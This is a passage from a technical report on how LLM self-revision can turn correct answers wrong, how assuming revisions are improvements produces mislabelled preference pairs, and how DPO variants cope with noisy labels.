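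When told where the mistake was, a model could usually continue from that point and improve the result, with little effect on answers that were already right. The models' main weakness was therefore finding the error.

More thorough checking produced more false alarms. Tyen and colleagues asked the model to check a whole solution for mistakes, then to check each step separately, and finally to reason at length about each step. Accuracy on correct solutions fell considerably from the first method to the last. They suggest that every extra check is another chance to report a mistake. If a model wrongly objects to 5 per cent of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it will object to at least one step in 46 per cent of correct 12-step solutions.

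GPT-4 is now an old model, but later work found similar difficulties. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when they could see a correct solution. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that error detection rates ranged from 10 per cent for a Claude model to 82 per cent for GPT-3.5. Judging which model would be the safer critic also requires their false alarm rates, because a critic that objects to everything detects every error.

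In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning in separate steps, find the first faulty step and continue again from just before it. This produced gains of 15 to 31 per cent when an answer key decided which solutions needed correction. The key also prevented correct solutions from being revised, so $e$ was zero. The gains show that models can locate and fix an error when they are correctly told there is one.

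In an ordinary revision loop, the same willingness to repair leads a model to change good work after it wrongly finds a fault. This happened in most of the MatSciBench cases where revision turned a correct answer into a wrong one. When the code reviewers in Farrag's study rejected working programs, they did limited damage because most of their unnecessary fixes left the programs working.

### Chance, unreadable answers and authorship

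Some harmful flips would occur even if the request to revise had no effect. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two attempts at one question can differ. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its revision is a second, independent attempt. On average, 90 answers would go from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right. The harm rate would be 10 per cent, although accuracy wouldn't change.

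The two kinds of flip also balance when some questions are harder than others. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer to a particular question, each kind of flip has probability $p(1-p)$. Chance can therefore explain a substantial harm rate, but not consistent falls in accuracy like those on MatSciBench and in Huang and colleagues' experiments. To find how much of a harm rate comes from revision itself, researchers would have to compare it with the rate for a fresh second attempt. Zhang's counts don't include that comparison.

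Chance flips should also vary between attempts, so a majority vote like the one Bilal and colleagues used can suppress them. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for Sonnet editing clean code in all 25 runs.

Unreadable answers made some of Zhang's results hard to interpret. They are a more serious problem for the evidence from short questions, because a grading program counts them as wrong. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen and colleagues separated unreadable answers from real changes of answer. Revision appeared to lower a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's GSM8K score by 21.3 points when the prompts often led models to run out of space before answering, but by only 1.7 points with better prompts and more space.

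Real changes were concentrated in the smallest models. The models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters changed 7 to 20 per cent of their readable answers in five of six tests, with a net loss in all five. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed fewer than 1 per cent on most short-answer tasks. Every model always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain the small models' changes.

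The larger models may have kept their answers partly because the review prompt told them to do so unless they found errors. Two other wordings made little difference to the 4-billion-parameter model's readable answers, but neither encouraged switching. These results weaken the case that capable models often abandon correct short answers under a mild instruction. They have little bearing on the damage in CAVE-Bench or the needless edits to code, where researchers examined the agent's changes instead of extracting an answer from its text.

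Another possibility is that models treat their own writing differently from anyone else's. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, offered four mid-range models edits to drafts that had failed to follow an instruction, for example by leaving out a required keyword. A program had confirmed that each edit would fix the failure. Across 85 drafts, the model that wrote the draft rejected the edit 15.3 per cent of the time, and a different model rejected it 20.4 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points lower to 2.7 points higher for the model that wrote the draft, so the experiment found no clear effect of authorship. It tested only good edits, and a model might still be more or less willing to accept a harmful edit to its own draft.

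## How a bad revision becomes a wrong training label

When a pipeline assumes revisions are improvements and labels a harmful flip as one, preference training pushes the model away from the correct answer. How often this happens depends on how the developer builds the pairs and on the ratio of harmful flips to recoveries.

### Building pairs from revisions

The simplest method makes one training pair per prompt, with the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. Revising more than once allows more possible pairs. For *ARIES*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a prompt and then rewrite its answer three times. One of their two selection methods always labels the first answer as rejected and the fourth as chosen, although they acknowledge that not every round improves the answer.

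This rule suited their model better than it would suit most, because they had first trained it to revise. Three rounds of revision raised its win rate from 18.6 to 27.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to open-ended prompts with those of a GPT-4 model. When a similar model with ordinary DPO training revised its answers, its win rate fell from 16.7 to 12.6 per cent. For that model, the rule would have labelled the weaker set of answers as the better one.

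A pipeline could also rank each version in the chain above all earlier ones. If four successive answers to the coat question are 96, 100, 96 and 96 euros, this gives six pairs. One correctly puts 100 above 96, two wrongly put 96 above 100, and three compare 96 with 96. Comparing only the first and last answers avoids the two wrong labels but also loses the correct one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta ranked answers for Llama 3. Annotators chose between answers from two models, rated how much better the chosen one was, and for some prompts then improved it. For those prompts, Meta ranked the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer third. Annotators could edit the answer themselves or give the model feedback and have it refine its own answer, so not all of the edits were written by people.

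The ranking of chosen over rejected comes from a direct comparison, but the edited answer seems to be ranked above the chosen one because the edit was meant to improve it. The paper doesn't describe a direct comparison of the edited and chosen answers. Still, a person wrote or requested each edit, and Meta reviewed the quality of the collected data, so this label has more support than one given to a model's unsupervised revision.

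### Minimal revisions by a stronger model

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a whole dataset from assumed labels. Their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), addresses a weakness of ordinary preference pairs. Two independent answers can differ in length, structure, tone and content, and the label doesn't show which difference made one better. If the chosen answer is a light edit of the rejected one, the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn.

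CLAIR builds each pair in three steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that the researchers want to improve, answers a prompt. Its answer becomes the rejected one.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, receives the prompt and the answer with instructions to act as a teacher and "minimally improve a student's answer". It reasons about what to change, then makes the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, copying the parts that need no correction.
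3. The revision becomes the chosen answer.

This produced about 29,000 pairs from 32,000 prompts. The researchers discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the answer's length too much. They don't describe checking whether a revision was more correct than its draft, or comparing the two at all, so the accuracy of the labels depends entirely on whether GPT-4 Turbo followed its instructions successfully.

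In the paper's example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The draft gives the number in Paris as two in one place and three in another. The revision corrects the first figure but also adds an unrequested remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", and the label rewards both changes.

The revisions were only slightly closer to their drafts than independent answers were. On average, a CLAIR pair shared 43.1 per cent of its tokens, compared with 39.1 per cent for two answers that Llama wrote independently and 24.4 per cent for a Llama answer and one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote without seeing it. Turning one answer into the other took an average of 1,108 single-character edits for the CLAIR pairs, 1,258 for the Llama pairs and 1,607 for the GPT-4 Turbo pairs. Since 1,108 characters is roughly 200 words of text, "minimal" understates how much the revisions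 changed.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each set and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. They saved 18 versions of the model during each training run. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the best version and for the average of all 18. APO-zero is a training objective that the same paper introduces.

| Source of the chosen answer | Training objective | Best version | Average |
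|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 |
| Better of two Llama answers, picked by a judge | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Better of two Llama answers, picked by a judge | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 |
| New answer by GPT-4 Turbo | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 |

The largest gain raised Llama's score from 41.45 to 49.10 per cent, closing 45 per cent of its gap with GPT-4 Turbo. But that model was the best of 18 versions, and training on the same pairs with DPO produced almost no gain on this test. On a later edition of the test, the best CLAIR model gained 5.95 points and the best model trained on judged pairs 5.35, a much smaller difference. The judged pairs did better on AlpacaEval 2.

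The results are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were useful on average, but they don't show how many individual labels were wrong. The bottom two rows also show that training can fail even when the labels are plausible. GPT-4 Turbo's new answers were presumably better than Llama's in most cases, yet training on those pairs made Llama worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant differences between the two models' answers.

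### When the chosen answer is worse than the model's own

A preference label records only which of two answers is better, so both may be poor. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the chosen answers score about 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones about 6, and a model whose answers already score 9. Every label is correct, but raising the probability of the chosen answers could still make the model worse.

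In UltraFeedback, the popular preference dataset that supplied the prompts, about 80 per cent of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can raise both probabilities, lower both, or move them in opposite directions.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) specifies which way each probability should move. With $r(y) = \beta\,s(y)$, where $s(y)$ is the shift in log-probability from the DPO formula, its two main versions are:

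$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(r(y_r)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(r(y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It is meant for data whose chosen answers are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's by more, and is meant for data whose chosen answers are worse than the model's own. The results fit this reasoning. APO-zero worked best on CLAIR, where APO-down lowered Llama's score by an average of 5.22 points. APO-down worked best on UltraFeedback's existing pairs.

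The choice between these objectives applies to a whole dataset, but a harmful flip affects one pair. CLAIR treats the model's own answer as the rejected one, even when the revision is worse. APO-zero would then raise the probability of the bad revision and lower that of the good draft. The paper suggests choosing the objective for each pair based on reward model scores, but leaves this to future work.

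### Counting the wrong labels

When answers are either correct or incorrect, a draft and its revision form a decisive pair if exactly one is correct, and a tied pair if both are correct or both incorrect. An assumed label is right on a decisive pair when revision produced a recovery and wrong when it produced a harmful flip. With $n_h$ harmful flips and $n_r$ recoveries, the label error rate is

$$E = \frac{n_h}{n_h + n_r} = \frac{A_0 H}{A_0 H + (1-A_0)R}$$

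where $A_0$ is again the accuracy of the drafts, $H$ the harm rate and $R$ the recovery rate. Revision lowers accuracy exactly when harmful flips outnumber recoveries. In that case $E$ is above one half, so most of the labels on decisive pairs are wrong.

Zhang didn't train models on the revisions or report label errors, so the last three columns below are calculated from the transition counts in the 29-model study. The share of incorrect revisions matters for imitation.

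| Model and task | Harmful flips | Recoveries | Label error rate | Tied pairs | Incorrect revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 | 96 | 29.4% | 95.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 159 | 122 | 56.6% | 91.4% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 44 | 381 | 10.4% | 67.8% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 | 130 | 25.3% | 86.8% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 | 301 | 14.2% | 84.4% | 22.2% |
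| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 | 213 | 18.7% | 88.3% | 28.5% |

Of these six models, Llama-3.1-8B has the highest harm rate but the lowest label error rate, at 10.4 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B has a much lower harm rate, yet 159 of its 281 decisive labels would be wrong, or 57 per cent (about 51 to 62 per cent, allowing only for sampling error). The 8B model's label error rate may be too low to apply generally, because unfinished or badly formatted drafts probably inflated its recoveries.

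A developer who improves the drafts without changing the reviser can therefore get worse labels. In the earlier example of two models with the same harm and recovery rates, the label error rate would be 7.0 per cent for the model that starts at 60 per cent accuracy (12 wrong labels and 160 right ones) and 48.7 per cent for the one that starts at 95 per cent (19 wrong and 20 right).

Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. In each of those 39, assuming that the revision was better would mislabel more than half of the pairs in which only one answer was correct, though sometimes only slightly more than half. On MatSciBench, the five models together changed 342 answers for the worse and 233 for the better, so the same assumption would mislabel 59.5 per cent of those pairs.

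Counting ties can make the share of wrong labels look small. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, 159 of the 3,270 pairs (4.9 per cent) have wrong labels, but only 3.7 per cent have labels that favour the right answer. The remaining 91.4 per cent are ties, and their labels carry no information about which answer is correct.

### What tied pairs teach

A tied pair has no effect on DPO if the draft and revision are identical. Their log-probabilities shift by the same amount whatever the model's weights are, so the gap between the shifts stays at zero. Many ties on yes-or-no questions would have no effect for this reason if the pairs stored only the final answers. When the texts differ, training favours whatever distinguishes the revision, which may be clearer reasoning, an extra caveat or just a different layout.

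*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding near-tied pairs to DPO training data. For translation, a model translated each sentence 32 times, and an automatic metric scored the results against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a near-tied pair, with the marginally higher one labelled as chosen. For summarization, the near-tied pairs were those that an earlier DPO model separated least.

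Adding the tied pairs lowered performance on all three tasks (two in translation, one in summarisation) at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the trained model closer to that reference. Chen and colleagues explain the second effect with DPO's ideal solution. If $\gamma$ is the true probability that the chosen answer wins a comparison, the ideal gap satisfies

$$\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,] = \log\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

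For a true tie, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the right-hand side is zero, so the ideal model leaves the two answers' relative probabilities unchanged. In the translation experiments, where half of the pairs were ties, this noticeably limited the model's improvement.

That explanation assumes the winner of a tie is chosen at random, but with assumed labels the revision always wins. If revisions share a recognisable trait, such as greater length, a model can reduce its loss on tied pairs by favouring that trait, even though it is unrelated to correctness. Ties could therefore push the model consistently towards that trait instead of keeping it from changing.

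Chen and colleagues also tried two versions of DPO that treat a tie as a third possible outcome. For a pair marked as tied, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two outputs' implicit rewards is zero. These versions could train on ties without the drop in performance seen in ordinary DPO. But someone has to mark the ties first, and that doesn't happen when every revision is assumed to be better than the original.

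Many developers remove ties. For Llama 3, Meta kept pairs in which annotators rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar answers. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a rule that compares answers on one criterion at a time, such as support from the source or correctness, until the answers differ. The rule kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons and discarded the rest as ties. A pipeline that labels by order doesn't remove ties, so it would have kept all 3,600.

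### Imitating a bad revision

Supervised fine-tuning never uses the draft, so the relevant measure is the share of all revisions that are wrong, not the label error rate. This share includes revisions whose drafts were also wrong, and it ranks the two Llama models in the table in the opposite order. Only 10.4 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's decisive labels are wrong, but 57.0 per cent of its revisions are, so a model imitating them would mostly copy wrong answers. Most of Llama-3.1-70B's decisive labels are wrong, but 88.2 per cent of its revisions are correct.

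*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between fine-tuning and DPO by counting the sections with bold headings in a model's answers. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer was labeled better than a two-section one raised it from 5.9 to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the labels reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

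Imitation moved the model towards the level of the examples, while DPO moved it far beyond either example, in the direction of the difference between them. The same happened with general quality, but to a lesser degree. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of answers from weaker models, imitating the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

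These pairs were not drafts and revisions, but the results suggest which revision errors matter for DPO and which matter for imitation. When the draft and revision are both wrong, they can still make a useful DPO pair if the revision contains better reasoning, whereas imitation would teach the model a wrong answer. A harmful flip, in which a correct draft is revised into a wrong answer, is bad for both methods. Imitation trains the model on one bad example, while DPO lowers the probability of the correct draft relative to the wrong revision.

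A model trained on revisions can also learn faults unrelated to correctness. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on constitutional revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The final model tended to repeat polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang attributed this to the emojis but didn't test the explanation by retraining on cleaned revisions.

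A later round of DPO didn't remove the fault, even though GPT-4o had judged the answer pairs. GPT-4o could only choose between two answers written by the fine-tuned model, which had already learned from the faulty revisions.

### Labels from a judge

A judge's error rate on decisive pairs depends on how well it compares answers, whereas the error rate of assumed labels, $E$, depends on how often revision helps. A judge that is right on a share $q$ of the decisive pairs gives more accurate labels than assumed ones when $1-q$ is less than $E$. To meet that condition, a judge would need more than 43.4 per cent accuracy on Llama-3.1-70B's BoolQ pairs and more than 89.6 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K pairs.

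A judge can also report a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge answer "no preference" because forcing a choice between two equally correct or incorrect solutions adds noise. Because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and its preference counts only if the two verdicts agree.

In *ARIES*, Zeng and colleagues compared their first-and-last rule with a reward model that picked the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from each chain. After two rounds of training, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate without revision rose from 18.6 to 29.7 per cent with the rule and to 46.8 per cent with the reward model. They say the rule inevitably adds noise to the data. But fewer wrong labels may explain only part of the gap, because choosing the best and worst of four answers also created larger differences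 in quality.

A score is weaker evidence when the scorer also made the revision. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on minimal revisions much like CLAIR's, but kept a pair only if the revision changed enough text and scored sufficiently higher than the original. The same teacher model wrote the revision and scored it with access to its own diagnosis of the original's faults and the original's score. If the diagnosis was false, it could bias the teacher toward scoring an unnecessary change as an improvement.

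Assumed labels can work as well as judged ones. Geng and colleagues built preference pairs by always labelling a 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5 per cent of these labels, but training on them gave an average score of 63.4 across 11 tests, compared with 62.9 for training on GPT-4o's labels.

They also proved that, for a simple classifier and under some further conditions, training can succeed despite wrong labels if the chosen answers are correct more often overall than the rejected ones. Drafts and revisions meet this condition only if revision raises accuracy, which it failed to do in nearly half of Zhang's combinations.

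## What randomly wrong labels do to preference training

The simplest kind of wrong label is a random one. Researchers often study random errors because they can create them exactly, by taking a correctly labelled dataset and swapping the chosen and rejected answers of each pair with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers contain. Most methods for training on unreliable labels assume something like this.

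Take two answers, A and B, and let $p$ be the chance that a fair comparison favours A. After the swaps, a label favours A if the comparison favoured A and the label survived, or if the comparison favoured B and the label was swapped:

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips therefore pull every preference towards an even split, multiplying its distance from 0.5 by $1-2\varepsilon$. As with ties, DPO's ideal gap between the two answers is the log-odds of the labels, which is now $\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$. If $p$ is 0.95 and 10 per cent of labels are flipped, $p'$ is 0.86 and the ideal gap falls from 2.94 to 1.82. The table continues the example.

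| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A | Ideal gap | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 1 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 77% | 1.21 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 41% | −0.36 | no number is enough |

The last column uses a result from *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). The paper proves, for a simplified model, that a corrected form of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to guarantee the same quality.

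When half the labels are randomly wrong, they carry no information, and above that rate the model learns to prefer the worse answer. Labels that assume every revision is an improvement can exceed this rate; for Llama-3.1-70B on yes-or-no questions, 56.6 per cent of them would be wrong. If those errors were random, they would turn a 95 per cent preference for the better answer into a log-odds gap of about −0.24.

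When fewer than 50 per cent of the labels are wrong, the ideal model still ranks every pair correctly, though with less confidence, because it has seen enough labels for the errors to average out. A real model trains on a limited number of pairs for a limited number of steps. Im and Li analyse this more realistic case in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* and describe how the decline in performance on new pairs depends on the noise rate and the number of samples.

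### How a wrong label pulls on the model

A pair's margin, $m = \beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]$, is the amount by which the model favours the answer labelled as chosen. The derivative of the pair's DPO loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, so the pair's weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, is larger when the model favours the answer labelled as rejected.

Suppose the model already favours the better answer by 2. If the label is right, $m$ is 2 and the weight is 0.12. If the label is wrong, $m$ is −2 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the correct labels have a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.107, and the wrong ones have 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.088, in the opposite direction. A tenth of the labels thus supplies 45 per cent of the total weight. As the model favours the better answer more strongly, the wrong labels gain weight until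 they cancel out the correct ones, which is how DPO arrives at the smaller gap.

Correct and wrong labels cancel out only if they act on the same pair or on similar ones. Most datasets have a single label per pair, and a model with billions of weights can fit a mislabelled pair by learning details unique to its text. Widening the margin also always lowers the loss further, whether the label is right or wrong. With enough passes through the data, the model can memorise the wrong labels.

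In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report results that fit this account. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts after flipping 20 per cent of the labels. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's summaries in 56.8 per cent of comparisons after one pass through the data, but in only 48.6 per cent after three. With no added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent between its first and second passes. The study didn't directly check whether the models had memorised particular pairs.

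### How much random flips harm ordinary DPO

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, to generate eight responses to each summary or dialogue prompt, and paired the responses at random. A reward model with 11 billion parameters labelled the better response in each pair, and they treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted between 5 and 50 per cent of the labels, trained T5-Large with DPO, and used the same reward model to compare its responses from before and after training.

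Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the share was below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong, but made the model worse at 50 per cent.

The ideal gap, by contrast, falls fastest at low noise rates. One likely reason for the difference is that a win rate depends mainly on which answers a model favours, and a smaller gap in the right direction can still produce the better answer. Close to 50 per cent, the majority of correct labels is so small that chance patterns in a finite dataset can outweigh it. The steep rise in the number of pairs needed is consistent with this.

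Gao and colleagues also concentrated the label errors in pairs of similar quality, which did about as much harm as flipping labels uniformly at random at the same overall rate. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, didn't reduce the harm and sometimes increased it.

Removing the pairs the reward model was least confident about helped when errors were concentrated in close pairs, even though the threshold that worked well discarded over half of the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped uniformly at random, because clear and close pairs were then equally likely to be wrong, so filtering left the share of wrong labels unchanged. The successful result is optimistic because the confidence scores came from the same reward model that determined which labels were correct.

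### Losses that use a known error rate

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats each label as probably right. With $\mathcal{L}(c,r)$ for the DPO loss under the given label and $\mathcal{L}(r,c)$ for the loss with the answers swapped, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the model gives the label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. Above that, the update pushes the margin back down, because greater certainty about the label no longer reduces the loss. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this loss in *Marco-o1 v2* to train small models on reasoning examples.

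The cap limits memorisation but doesn't undo the flips. The loss gives the swapped label a weight of $\varepsilon$, which on average has the same effect as flipping that share of the labels again. In the example, 10 per cent flips reduce a preference of 0.95 to 0.86, and the conservative loss with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is minimised at 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.788. The ideal gap falls from 1.82 to 1.31, further from the true 2.94. If the labels were clean, the loss would be minimised at 0.86 instead of the true 0.95.

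Robust DPO, the method that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. Let $\mathcal{L}^+$ be the DPO loss under the correct label and $\mathcal{L}^-$ the loss under the wrong one. The dataset shows the correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected robust loss is

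$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}^+ - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}^-\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}^- - \varepsilon\mathcal{L}^+\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\mathcal{L}^+}{1-2\varepsilon} = \mathcal{L}^+$$

The $\mathcal{L}^-$ terms cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$ equals $1-2\varepsilon$. On average, training therefore minimises the loss it would have had with clean labels.

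The correction adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every pair's weight. At 10 per cent flips, this adds 0.125. In the earlier example, the weight on a correctly labelled pair doubles from 0.12 to 0.24, while the weight on a mislabelled pair rises only from 0.88 to 1.01. Correct labels then contribute 0.220 in total, and wrong labels contribute 0.101 in the opposite direction. The difference, 0.119, equals the weight DPO would apply with clean labels.

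As a result, every update is larger, including those in the wrong direction, and the weight never falls to zero, however confident the model becomes. Robust DPO therefore needs enough data for the errors to cancel, and it makes the model more likely to memorise single pairs.

The robust loss also depends on the right value of $\varepsilon$. In effect, it solves the flip equation for the true preference, which gives $(p'-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $p' = 0.86$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this recovers 0.95. If the labels are clean and the developer still sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 1.06. No model can assign a probability above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. For a public dialogue dataset whose rate is unknown, they tried four values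 from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best.

### Methods that look for the wrong labels

A developer who assumes that every revision is better has no estimate of $\varepsilon$. Several methods don't need one because they judge each pair by the model's own margin.

Liang and colleagues begin by changing the loss so that it stops favouring pairs the model resists. Their method, ROPO, combines a small amount of the DPO loss with a larger amount of a simpler term, $\sigma(-m)$. Random flips change the expected value of this term to

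$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is now the margin under the correct label. The flips add a constant and shrink the rest, but as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the minimum stays in the same place. The disadvantage is that this term alone turns every majority into a certainty. An answer that 55 per cent of people prefer gets the same treatment as one that 95 per cent prefer, which is one reason for keeping some of the DPO loss.

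With the mixture used in the main experiments, a pair has a weight of about 1 when the model is undecided, 0.59 when its margin is −2 and 0.27 when its margin is −5. Under DPO, the last of these would be 0.99. ROPO then alternates between two further steps:

1. It ranks the pairs by loss and drops those with the highest losses, 20 per cent of the data in the main experiments.
2. For each dropped prompt, the model writes new answers. ROPO pairs them with the original answers, labels the originals as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

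Step 2 also relies on an assumed label, since nobody compares the new answers with the old ones. A prompt whose label was wrong can return with another wrong label if the model's new answer is better than the original.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is right. The calculation combines the model's current opinion, $\sigma(m)$, with an estimate $\eta$ of how often the labeller is correct:

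$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)\,\eta}{\sigma(m)\,\eta + \sigma(-m)\,(1-\eta)}$$

If the labeller is right 90 per cent of the time and the margin is −2, $w$ is 0.55, so the label is barely more likely to be right than wrong. The model then trains on the given label with weight $w$ and on the swapped label with weight $1-w$. The new estimate of $\eta$ is the average $w$ over that labeller's pairs. At a margin of −2, the net push towards the given label is 0.43, about half of DPO's, and at −5 it is only 0.05. Cao and colleagues prove that repeating these steps recovers each labeller's true reliability, but only if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences.

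Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further by allowing the method to reverse a label or treat the pair as a tie. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the margin of every pair in the batch.
2. Express each margin as a distance $z$ from the running average, in standard deviations.
3. Divide the pair's weight among three possibilities. A high $z$ favours "correct", a low $z$ favours "flipped", and a $z$ near zero favours "tie".
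4. Combine three losses using those weights. One widens the margin, one widens it in the opposite direction, and one pulls it towards zero.
5. Mix the result with the ordinary DPO loss, relying more on the correction when one possibility clearly dominates.

The model trains with ordinary DPO alone during a warm-up period, because its margins mean little at first and using them to correct labels can reinforce its mistakes. When Cho and colleagues removed the warm-up and the confidence rule in step 5, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0 to 48.9 per cent.

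Measuring margins from the average also makes a correct label look suspicious if the model favours it less than most. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the average weight given to the possibility that a label was flipped was 0.47 for the flipped pairs and 0.20 for the others. There were four times as many of the others, so they received more than 60 per cent of the total weight. Some of them had probably been mislabelled in the original dataset, so not all of that weight was misplaced.

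### How well the corrections work

Liang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three of the corrections. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won when 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels were flipped. For general instructions, they compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and for summaries, with the dataset's preferred summaries.

| Method | Mistral-7B, general instructions | Llama-2-7B, summaries |
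|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3 / 63.6 / 58.9 | 52.2 / 47.4 / 43.0 |
| Robust DPO | 87.0 / 84.5 / 83.2 | 54.8 / 49.0 / 46.0 |
| ROPO | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

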